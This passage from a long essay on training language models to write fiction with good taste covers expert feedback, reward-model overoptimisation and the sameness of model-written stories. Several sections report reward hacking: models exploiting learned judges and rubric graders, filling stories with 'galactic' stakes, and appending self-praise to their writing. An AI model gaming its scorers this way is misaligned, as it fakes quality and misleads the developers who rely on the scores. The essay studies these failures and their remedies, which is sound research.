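Choosing pairs carefully can help more than adding pairs at random. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds pairs labelled as equally good. In the example above, a tie between two equally precise sentences, one plainer than the other, would push the weight on plainness towards zero. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) built training pairs to counter reward models' reliance on features such as length and formatting, but this reduced their average mismatch with human preferences by only 6.9 per cent. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026),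 a robot works out which features its earlier training left uncertain and asks a person about those. It learned what people wanted faster than a standard method, but it was moving objects on a table and had a short list of features. Nobody has such a list for prose, but an editor can still look for cases like the fog example, where her taste departs from the obvious rule.

### What experts leave out

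The editor could save the model some guesswork by explaining her choices, but experts often know more than they can say. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Experts also skip steps that seem obvious to them, so the editor might write that a scene drags without mentioning that it drags because readers already know the letter is forged.

Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, tried to recover these steps through conversation. An interviewer questions an expert about a creative judgement until more questions would produce invented reasons. The interviewer decides when to stop, because experts tend to stop too soon. An hour of conversation yields 10 to 20 written explanations, so the roughly 100 that Zou and Xu used would take an expert five to ten hours. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on these explanations and argue that so few are enough.

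Zou and Xu's evidence is thin. They measured whether the model's word predictions had become more sensitive to the literary constraints on a passage, and found an improvement on 20 test items (p = 0.041, one-sided). A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Nobody judged any stories written by the model. Zou and Xu also argue that a model that learns to appreciate writing must get better at producing it, because it uses the same probabilities for both. Nik Khah and Bahreini's results give reason to doubt this, since training their small models changed the stories they wrote a lot but hardly changed how they judged writing.

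Explanations can help even when they aren't the expert's own. In *Rewarding Creativity*, screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of stories but recorded only their choices, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write analyses. They kept an analysis only if Gemini agreed with the screenwriters whichever story was shown first, which left about 1,400. A model trained to write such analyses before choosing agreed with screenwriters on 68.3 per cent of 500 test pairs, compared with 54.1 per cent for a standard reward model of the same size. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so the analyses may not account for the whole difference.

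Chakrabarty and colleagues got a similar result with edited paragraphs. Two professional writers supplied five sample explanations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet imitated them to explain the rest of the training pairs. Adding these explanations raised a Llama judge's average agreement on the Writing Quality Benchmark from 57.6 to 70.2 per cent. But the study's best judge, a much smaller model, scored higher without explanations.

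### Nine experts and their criteria

Lin and colleagues tested whether an expert's stated criteria help a model imitate that expert. Three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry had scored business proposals that an AI system generated from patents. They scored each proposal on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Each expert then filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and the reasons for their scores on some sample proposals.

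The researchers adapted Llama 3.1 8B to each expert separately and counted how often it gave exactly the expert's score. They tried it with no examples, with a few scored examples in the prompt, with fine-tuning, and with model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's weights. The basic version of editing used the expert's background. The last two columns show how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they added the expert's criteria, and then both the criteria and the reasons.

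| Expert | No examples (%) | Examples in prompt (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Editing (%) | With criteria | With criteria and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 33.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| B | 23.2 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 31.9 | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 2.3 | 10.9 | 29.1 | 23.3 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| D | 9.4 | 30.4 | 45.9 | 20.3 | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| E | 17.5 | 22.8 | 21.5 | 22.8 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| F | 15.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
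| G | 15.0 | 19.1 | 31.0 | 31.7 | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| H | 14.4 | 30.3 | 32.8 | 34.4 | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 14.3 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 38.6 | −4.3 | −12.9 |
| Average | 16.1 | 27.1 | 33.3 | 29.4 | −3.2 | −5.1 |

Stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, made no difference for expert D and helped only expert A. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on tacit knowledge that their criteria left out. That may be true, but I'd expect incomplete criteria to help a little, and most of these lowered accuracy.

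There are other possible explanations. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have described standards they had since revised, or rationalized their earlier scores. Model editing may also be a bad way to teach criteria such as how to weigh market size, because researchers developed it mainly to correct facts. The experiment used only one small model and one editing method, so putting the criteria in the prompt of a much stronger model would be a fairer test.

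Counting exact matches also makes the results hard to interpret. A model that scored every proposal one point too high would have zero accuracy, even though it ranked the proposals perfectly. Averaged over the experts and stages of editing, accuracy was 36 per cent for technical validity but only 4 per cent for innovativeness, the quality closest to taste. Random guessing on a ten-point scale would get 10 per cent, so the model was probably using the wrong part of the scale. High accuracy can mislead too. Prompting and fine-tuning both matched expert B's scores exactly 43.5 per cent of the time, which could happen if both models had learned only B's most common score.

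In the experiment, editing with one example raised average accuracy from 16.1 to 21.7 per cent, and six examples raised it to 25.4, but further examples brought no consistent gain. The choice of example also mattered. Used alone, the best of ten examples added 8.0 points and the worst added 2.5. The same example could help with one expert and do little for another.

### Whose examples?

Experts often disagree, so a small set of examples depends heavily on who supplied it. Suppose one editor likes spare prose, another likes lush prose, and each labels half of the example pairs. Where their tastes conflict, their labels cancel out, and the model learns only what they share, such as a dislike of clichés. It might then write competent prose that neither editor loves.

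A developer can avoid this by following one editor, as many magazines do. But one editor's verdicts include lapses and may change over a few months, as many of the scores did in Lin and colleagues' retest. Even if they don't change, five verdicts are too few to rely on. If an expert reader matches the common verdict 82 per cent of the time, as in the earlier estimate for prompted models' writing, the chance that five independent verdicts all match it is 0.82⁵, about 37 per cent. So most sets of five would include at least one verdict that other experts would tend to reverse, and a model can't learn from five examples whether that verdict was a lapse or part of the editor's taste.

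### Which sentence earned the score?

A story can win a comparison because of its last line and despite a dreadful second paragraph. Working out which parts of a long piece of work earned its reward is called credit assignment. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the training program compares stories written for the same prompt by calculating an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

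Suppose that of eight stories, one scores 6, six score 5 and one scores 4. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the best story is two standard deviations above average and gets an advantage of 2. The program applies that 2 to every word fragment in the story, so if the story has a wonderful last line and a dreadful paragraph, both become more likely.

Over many stories, such errors tend to cancel out because bad paragraphs also appear in stories that lose, but this can take many verdicts. If a story has 40 sentences that contribute equally and independently to its score, the quality of the opening sentence correlates with the total at only 1/√40, or about 0.16. A developer would need about 160 scored stories for that correlation to be two standard errors above zero.

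Scoring each part separately would give the model more to learn from. But anruigu (2026), a practitioner who warns that their notes are a beginner's, points out that detailed rewards are easier to exploit, because a model can earn points for steps that don't improve the finished work.

Credit assignment seems manageable for short texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested their judge on paragraphs to which professional writers had made about eight edits each. When the researchers applied the edits one at a time, the median score rose by 0.2 with each edit. The judge had learned to score individual changes even though it had trained only on whole paragraphs, never half-edited ones.

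Pointing to the weak passages may not help much either. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), a language model edited machine-written paragraphs after either writers or a model had marked the weak passages. Expert readers gave both versions an average rank of 1.99 out of three, with 1 the best. The professionals' edits averaged 1.5 and the unedited paragraphs 2.51, so the professionals' advantage apparently came from fixing the problems. But machine clichés are easy to find, and it would be much harder to trace a flat ending to a decision in chapter two.

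### Perhaps the model already knows

Pretraining exposes a model to novels, reviews, writing manuals and arguments about them, so the model may already have learned many standards of judgement. A few examples may then be enough to select one. This is a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that models learn nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining. A 2023 experiment supports the hypothesis by showing that 1,000 examples were enough to turn a base model into a strong assistant.

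If the hypothesis holds for taste, the six pairs look less hopeless. A verdict can at best rule out half of the remaining standards, so five verdicts could pick one standard out of 32, and 20 could pick one out of about a million. But the standards have to disagree about the pairs. The first five pairs rule out a taste for purple prose but don't rule out most of the other standards.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the general idea precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They ask how short a program can be if it must bring a pretrained model up to a given level on a task, counting any examples, prompts or extra weights in the program. Their base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model to 72.2 per cent.

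Critics, including Lambert, have found that a few examples usually don't bring out a model's best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this, and their own base models sometimes needed programs of several gigabytes to reach their best scores. Their method also measures only the length of the final program, not the work needed to find it, which is a further problem when applying the idea to taste. For maths, the researchers could try many programs and check the answers. A 500-byte prompt that gives a model a superb editor's taste may well exist, but a developer might need hundreds of the editor's verdicts to recognise it.

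Small training sets can improve writing scores. *Scaling Creative Writing Beyond Story-Centric Data with Attribute-Guided Genre Expansion* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,000 examples from each of several collections. Examples from a collection covering many genres worked much better than the same number from two other writing collections, and the model's output grew more varied as the number of genres rose from 0 to 13. *R2-Write* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples, using requests on which a model's answers fell furthest short of good reference answers. This raised its WritingBench score from 71.8 to 80.7, compared with 85.9 for GPT-5.

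Model judges did the scoring in both studies, and thousands of demonstrations are far more than a few expert judgements. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's agreement on the Writing Quality Benchmark rose from 40.9 to 54.3 per cent, and Chakrabarty and colleagues found no further gain from adding more. This fits the idea that examples select a standard the model already has, but that standard wasn't very good. Imitating a particular author took much more material. Chakrabarty and Dhillon used 583 times as many word fragments for fine-tuning on authors' books as for prompting.

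The selection hypothesis is most plausible for common tastes, because the model's training data probably includes writing by hundreds of people who share them. It is less plausible for the taste of an editor hired for her unusual judgement.

### Taste through practice

The LessWrong essay *reinforcement learning agency and taste* agrees that pretraining largely determines what a model can become, but treats this as the obstacle. It argues that people develop taste by choosing what to attempt, attempting it and getting feedback. They form their own sense of how well the work is going and need outsiders only to keep that sense roughly accurate. If so, a few expert verdicts might teach a lot to a learner that chooses its own attempts and judges its own work.

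The essay mainly argues that training develops only the abilities a learner used in producing the work. A child who chooses, designs and carries out her own science project learns which questions are worth asking, while one who carries out someone else's learns only to carry out projects. The essay also cites an experiment in which Held and Hein raised pairs of kittens in matched visual surroundings. One kitten in each pair walked around while the other rode in a small gondola, and only the one that walked developed normal coordination between sight and movement.

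In pretraining, a model learns passively, by predicting text that other people chose. Reinforcement learning lets it act, but the essay argues that its internal structure has largely set by then, so later training can sharpen its abilities but not give it a radically new point of view. The essay proposes giving models some control over what they learn from, as early in training as possible.

This is mostly an argument from analogy. Kittens learning where to put their paws are very different from readers learning to judge prose, and many fine critics have never written a novel. The essay also defines taste as the ability to judge whether long, uncertain projects will succeed. That definition fits a mathematician choosing a problem better than it fits an editor choosing between two finished stories. The essay also notes that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour dramatically while barely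 changing its weights, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that later training can't do much. A developer could test part of the argument by training one copy of a model on expert verdicts about its own drafts, and another on the same number of verdicts about other writers' work.

### What the practice would cost

Practice with expert feedback requires an expert to read every attempt. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid professional writers $100 to rank ten sets of three short texts, or about $3.33 a text. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, each training step used 64 groups of eight responses, or 512 in total. A run of 200 such steps would produce 102,400 responses, and getting one expert opinion on each would cost about $340,000. Getting three opinions on each, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did, would cost more than $1 million, and full-length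 stories would cost more to judge.

Training would also have to pause at every step while the writers read. If a writer can rank ten sets in an hour, 18 writers working at once would need about an hour per step, or five 40-hour weeks for the whole run. A developer with $10,000 could afford 3,000 opinions and would run out of money during the sixth step.

The smaller reinforcement learning run in *R2-Write* lasted 400 steps with a batch of 32, or 12,800 responses. Judging them at the same rate would still cost about $43,000. *R2-Write* used DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge instead.

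## What happens when a model is trained to please a learned judge?

Few developers can afford to have people read every attempt, so they usually use a learned judge (a reward model or a model judge) to score the writing. The writing improves at first, but if training goes on long enough, it often gets worse while the judge's scores keep rising. This can happen even when the judge agrees with human readers most of the time.

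### How training finds a judge's weaknesses

Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories and a judge scores them out of ten. The judge scores 990 of them as a good reader would, and none of those gets more than 8. The other ten are dull stories that deserve a 4, but each ends with an astronaut's dying message to her daughter. The judge overrates these endings and gives all ten stories a 9.

An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem. Only about 2 per cent of random pairs include an astronaut story, so the weakness can lower the judge's accuracy by at most two percentage points. But a developer who publishes the judge's favourite of the 1,000 stories will always get an astronaut story.

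Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring stories more likely, so more stories in the next batch have astronaut endings. If each round of training multiplies the odds of an astronaut ending by 1.5, more than half of the stories will have one after 12 rounds, and 99 per cent after 23. The judge is still as accurate on the original test, but it now overrates almost everything the model writes.

### A formula from 2022

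This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Tracking true quality would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and used those as judges. They could then score any response with both the large model and a smaller one and see where the scores diverged.

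In the simplest version, the model writes many responses to a request and the judge picks the best. Gao and colleagues found that true quality then followed this formula:

true quality = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how much the chosen responses differ from what the starting model usually writes. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Choosing the best of 4 responses gives a d of about 0.8, and choosing the best of 1,000 about 2.4. The constant α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the judge's errors reduce it.

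With α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality starts at 0 and reaches 1.6 when d is 2. It peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, then falls to 1.6 at 8 and 0 at 10. Beyond that, the chosen responses are worse than the starting model's. These constants make the arithmetic easy but aren't realistic, because reaching a d of 5 would mean choosing the best of about 200 billion responses. The largest sample in the experiment was 60,000 responses, and quality under weak judges began to fall well before that. Larger judges had a smaller β, so they were safer to optimise against.

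Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, d(α − β log d). Quality falls more slowly with distance under this formula, but reinforcement learning also moves the model much further. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In this experiment, the penalty acted like stopping training early and didn't improve quality at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this might change with other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that use preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in those methods either.

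Gao and colleagues also considered why quality falls instead of levelling off. If a judge's errors were purely random, choosing responses with higher scores would still improve quality, but by less than the rise in score. If those errors were as large as the real differences in quality, a gain of 4 points in score would mean a gain of about 2 in quality. A decline suggests that the judge makes systematic errors on responses unlike those it learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

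Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train a reward model on a few expert verdicts, though newer models start with much more knowledge and may need fewer comparisons.

### Galactic stories

An experiment from October 2026 produced the same rise and fall with fiction. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 35 billion weights to write stories for *LitBench*'s prompts. The rewards came from *LitBench*'s judge, which was trained on Reddit votes. In each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, for a total of 102,400 stories.

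The researchers periodically tested the model on EQ-Bench's rubric, which they did not use in training. The judge's score rose throughout training, but the EQ-Bench score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and had dropped to 54.8 by the last step.

By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. A judge that scores each story separately can't detect this repetition, because a galactic empire isn't a flaw in a single story and the judge's input doesn't include the previous 500 stories that also had one.

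The model's written reasoning changed as well, although the judge never scored it. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the forum whose votes had trained the judge, rose from 1 per cent at the start of training to 59 per cent at the end.

### Penalising habits as they appear

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories with their scores. It looks for flaws in the high-scoring stories that the judge seems to be rewarding, and adds at most one new flaw to a list. It must find the flaw in stories for at least two different prompts. A smaller model then checks every new story against the list:

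reward = judge's score − 0.5 × number of listed flaws in the story

A story that scores 12 and has two of the flaws therefore gets a reward of 11. A flaw that raises the judge's score by 0.3 now lowers the reward overall, but one that raises the score by 0.8 still increases it. Once a flaw no longer appears in any of the sampled stories, the program removes it from the list.

GLM 5.2 wrote 15 penalties during the run. The first, at step 10, was for dialogue that sounds profound but is circular. Later ones covered stakes raised to a cosmic scale (such as a sheep whose existence prevents the destruction of a continent), sceptics who change their minds after one short speech, and endings that keep restating the theme.

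| Training | Best EQ-Bench score | EQ-Bench score at step 200 | Judge's average score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Judge with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Even at its best, the first run had a lower EQ-Bench score than Dynalize had at the end. But *LitBench*'s judge scored the first run 1.26 points higher. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means the judge would choose an average story from the first run over one from Dynalize about 78 per cent of the time.

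But a model grades the EQ-Bench stories too, and here that model was GLM 5.2, which also wrote the penalties. Dynalize may have partly trained the writing model to avoid whatever GLM 5.2 rates poorly. The researchers confirmed the benefit with two other graders when they trained a model to reply to counselling clients, but they didn't repeat that check for stories. The evidence for the decline without penalties is stronger, because GLM 5.2 wasn't used in that training run and counting the word "galactic" requires no judge.

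Some of the penalties are also debatable as literary criticism. One is for inventing a whole society as a transparent allegory, so a strict grader would penalize *Animal Farm*.

The researchers tried to correct the counselling judge by adding about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000. The new pairs targeted the known bad habits. The retrained judge was about as accurate on the test set as the old one (78.6 per cent, against 78.5), and the counselling model soon learned other ways to exploit it. The added pairs came from the model's own replies, sorted by a program, so new verdicts from psychologists might have helped more.

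### Goblins and self-praise

Similar habits have appeared in released products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the rise to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. This reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of "goblin".

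Goblins also became more common in answers without that personality. OpenAI thinks one cause was its reuse of model-written answers as fine-tuning examples, many of which mentioned goblins. By the time it understood the problem, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which also mentioned them often.

A judge can also reward a model for praising its own writing. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes models that learned to end a piece of creative writing with a long explanation of its merits. These explanations were about seven times as long after training with a standard reward model as after training with the paper's own method. They are easy to spot, unlike a fondness for goblins, and a developer could remove them before the judge sees the writing.

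### Rubrics as targets

A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model because anyone can read it and notice, for example, that it rewards every metaphor. A reward model's preference for stories about galactic empires can be hard to find among billions of weights. *POLARIS* trained its story-writing model on a detailed rubric, partly because reward models can become less reliable during training. As the writing model changes, its stories grow less like the ones the reward model learned from.

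A rubric still needs a grader, and a weak grader is easy to fool. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions. As training went on, the grader gave the model credit for criteria it had previously missed, and three stronger models checked these new credits. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader on medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The graders' most common mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

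Better grading didn't fix the faults in the rubrics themselves. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the model trained with the stronger grader, while judges who didn't use them preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The researchers suspect this happened because many criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and few penalised it for including too much. In fiction, the equivalent might be a story that has every required element and far too much description.

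Researchers have proposed ways to make rubrics harder to exploit and to detect when a model exploits them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds known biases to a grader so that researchers can see when a model begins to exploit them.

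But a rubric rewards only what someone has written down, so Baldo and colleagues keep the learned judge. A judge trained on Reddit votes can learn something about comic timing even if nobody can define it. Dynalize uses the learned judge for a story's merits and a written list for its faults. This division is sensible because it is much easier to describe a fault that has just turned up in several stories than to list in advance everything that makes a story good.

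### Hydrogen jukeboxes

Critics had noticed something like reward hacking in machine-written fiction before these experiments. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many people praised its creative writing. *AI Can't Write Good Fiction* describes a prompt asking R1 for a story that the flash fiction magazine *SmokeLong* might accept. In the story's opening sentence, a woman finds that her shadow has come loose and is lying under the kitchen table "like a serpent made of smoke".

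"Hydrogen Jukeboxes", an essay by the blogger Nostalgebraist, analyses R1's fiction. It borrows the poet Allen Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick" for a flashy phrase that impresses the reader at first glance. R1's stories are full of these phrases, and many follow a simple formula of joining something abstract to something the reader can see or touch. In another machine-written story, a jar of laughter breaks and the sound forms a pool on the floor.

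Scott Alexander, also a blogger, bases a theory of taste on the essay. He thinks bad taste is the overuse of easy tricks that nearly everyone likes at first, but that people who know the form well grow tired of. His other examples include children's posters crammed with rainbows and smiling animals. In his view, a model with limited ability, under pressure to impress untrained raters, will learn a few such tricks and use them constantly. But he also points out that if artists gave up everything that pleases people easily, hardly anyone would enjoy the art that was left.

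This theory fits the galactic stories well. People tire of a trick when they see it repeatedly, as the experts who rated 431 five-sentence stories may have done. A learned judge that scores one story at a time doesn't lower its scores when a trick recurs across stories.

The theory is less convincing as an account of R1. Alexander calls R1 a small model, but it has 671 billion weights, of which it uses only 37 billion for each word fragment. He also supposes that people with little training rated its writing. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of the training, the reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of responses compared by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

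R1 may therefore have learned its purple prose from a model's taste rather than the public's, since model judges often mistake ornate writing for creative writing. During the final stage, its score on AlpacaEval, in which a version of GPT-4 compares answers, rose from 62 to 88 per cent. R1 had become better at pleasing a model judge, though its answers may also have become more useful. It could also have picked up the style from its fine-tuning examples, which included creative writing.

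The Dynalize experiment supports Nostalgebraist and Alexander's general suspicion that training for approval can fill a model's fiction with superficial effects. However, most of the habits it found concerned plot, dialogue and length, and few resembled eyeball kicks. To find out where phrases like the smoke serpents come from, a developer could count them in the stories a model writes before and after each stage of training.

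## Why do models' stories resemble one another?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, prompted a language model for short stories that begin "Without a goodbye". In three of the results, a woman named Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. Each would make a decent opening on its own, but a judge that reads one story at a time can't detect the repetition, as the "galactic" stories showed. If the judge gives a story 8 out of 10, a hundred copies of it also average 8, the same as a hundred different stories of equal quality.

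Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that whether similarity matters depends on the task. A parent who wants one bedtime story loses nothing if another family gets the same one, but a magazine editor choosing among 300 submissions needs them to differ. Similarity is also a problem for developers, because reinforcement learning stalls once a model's attempts are all variants of one another, as *PRISM* (2026) points out. Near-copies with equal scores all get an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

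### Quality, novelty and diversity

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides creativity into quality (how well a response does its job), novelty (how far it departs from ordinary responses) and diversity (how much a model's responses differ from one another). Novelty and diversity are separate, because a model could tell the same unusual story every time or write many different stories that are all stale.

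A model can get much better at its tasks without its output becoming more varied. Researchers scored 17 models, none newer than 2025, on eight tasks that included story writing, word association, mathematics and programming. Qwen2.5-72B scored well above the much smaller OLMo2-7B on quality (0.53 against 0.41), but their diversity scores were almost the same (0.63 and 0.64).

The novelty measures often disagreed, and one pair had a correlation of −0.25. Hou and colleagues explain that novelty must be measured against something, such as existing web text or known solutions to a problem, and each task used a different comparison. Diversity can be measured from the model's output alone. But some of the diversity scores don't capture the Elara problem. One task asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible and scores how much they differ, so a model could list the same ten every time and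 still do well.

### How alike are two stories?

The simplest measures count shared words. One of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It misses a story retold in new words, so researchers often use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard calculation, cosine similarity, gives 1 for lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues then define diversity as:

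diversity = 1 − average similarity over all pairs

If three stories have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their diversity is 0.2, or 20 per cent. But embeddings also reflect subject matter. Two stories about bears will look similar even if one is a thriller, so these figures mean little without human stories on the same subject for comparison.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories written by models with stories written by people. The researchers took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts and two popular human stories for each, posted within 15 minutes of each other so that neither author was likely to have borrowed from the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, each wrote two stories per prompt. An annotator read three stories for the same prompt, one marked as the reference, and chose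 which of the other two was closer to it in theme, events and outcome. The annotator was told to ignore style, setting and names.

People judged 100 of these triplets, with two annotators for each, and agreed 86 per cent of the time. When the reference came from one model and the choice was between a human story and a different model's story, they picked the other model's story 91 per cent of the time.

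The researchers used 53,240 triplets, each with a reference story and two candidates, to test which candidate was closer to the reference. GPT-5 summarised each story's theme, events and outcome, and the researchers compared embeddings of the summaries. This method agreed with the annotators 82 per cent of the time. When the reference was by a model and one candidate was by a human, the human story was closer in only 9 to 17 per cent of cases. For most of the larger models, a second story by the same model was closer than the other candidate 80 to 90 per cent of the time. When the reference was by a human, a second human story was closer only 30.8 per cent of the time.

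That last figure means a human story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. If the human stories were points spread evenly around a circle, with all the models' stories at the centre, a human story would be closer to another human story than to a model's only a third of the time, which is near the 30.8 per cent measured. The match is partly luck, because real stories differ in far more than two ways. But the picture fits the researchers' conclusion that the leading models write a kind of average story, which is fairly close to everyone's and lacks the range of human writing.

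They also think that larger models and more training push stories towards this average. In a separate test that counted only GPT-5's most confident choices, a second human story won 6.8 per cent of the time against four leading models and 50 per cent against three versions of a small OLMo model. The small model's stories were unlike people's. But the two groups of models differ in much more than size, so the test is weak evidence about scale.

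Comparing stories by one model with stories by different people is also slightly unfair, because a single novelist might well repeat herself too. This objection doesn't apply to comparisons between different models, whose stories still strongly resemble one another.

Extended reasoning had little effect on how much models repeated themselves. It raised the rate at which Qwen3's outputs matched one another from 83.5 to 89.8 per cent, while the researchers reported that OLMo's reasoning version repeated itself slightly less than the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues found that telling models to think step by step before writing a story raised diversity only from 22.2 to 23.2 per cent.

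### Time is a river

Models' short texts also resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on what chatbot users had asked, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. The 1,250 responses to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two visible clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

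A model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case. However, the study has no human answers to the same requests, and many people would also compare time to a river.

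Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may resemble one another because developers use overlapping data, or because one model's output ends up in another's training set, but they didn't test either explanation. Thennal D K and Hatzel's results offer some support for the idea that models are alike when they share an origin. Their three small OLMo models were successive versions built on one base model, and outputs from any two of them were almost as similar as outputs from a single one.

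### Tidy endings

Characters written by different models also share traits. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the protagonists of 200 human-written stories from Reddit with those of 4,400 stories by eight models. A Llama model classified each protagonist on eight scales from literary theory, one of which separates characters whose story is settled by the end from those whose fate stays open.

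Most of the models' stories resolved the protagonist's arc, while most of the human stories left it open. The models' protagonists were also more likely to be stylised types, to change during the story and to stand for an idea. Brei and colleagues suspect that such characters help to deliver a moral.

In the study, both human and model stories overwhelmingly had protagonists whose thoughts and motives were clear to the reader, so it didn't find that models explain their characters more than people do. The models' endings weren't always tidy, and closure was one of the traits that varied most when models wrote repeatedly from the same prompt. The results may not describe current models, because the models tested were small or old (the best known was GPT-4o mini). The classifier was also less accurate than human annotators.

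### A preference for the familiar

Zhang and colleagues blame much of the narrowing on the people who label preference pairs. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If annotators share this bias, the reward a model learns from is:

reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the text under the base model)

The base model assigns high probabilities to typical text, so a positive α means that typical answers get a bonus. The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that annotators had rated equally correct. The more typical answer in a pair tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, and α came out at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model.

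If β is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, the best the trained model can do is to give each response a probability proportional to:

(base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two coffee jokes are equally funny, and the base model produces the first 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is 6. The odds of the first joke rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁶, or about 11, so the trained model produces it 92 per cent of the time. Adding more annotators wouldn't remove the bias, because they share it.

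Random errors in a judge can have a similar effect. If a reward model scores one of two equally good jokes 0.2 higher, the formula multiplies that joke's odds by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7. Jiang and colleagues found that the scores of reward models and model judges correlated less with human ratings for responses that people liked about equally. Correlations tend to fall whenever the measured differences are small, but these are the cases in which training should keep several answers likely.

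The evidence for α comes from ratings of general answers, and two equally correct answers may still differ in clarity. Typical wording is often clearer, so some of the apparent bias toward it may be good judgement. The 60-model story study is better evidence for fiction, because its general readers gave lower ratings to stories that differed from the rest. Its experts rated such stories higher, so training on expert verdicts might narrow a model's range less.

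Preferences can't be the whole cause either. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from a Tülu model with 70 billion weights at successive stages of training. The base model scored 45.4 per cent, the version fine-tuned on demonstrations 20.8, and the version trained on preferences 10.8. The largest drop therefore came before the model had learned from any preference pairs. Some of the lost variety was probably just incoherence. The first drop may also not be inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning can move models towards the diversity of the target data, whether they start out too varied or not varied enough.

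### Asking for five

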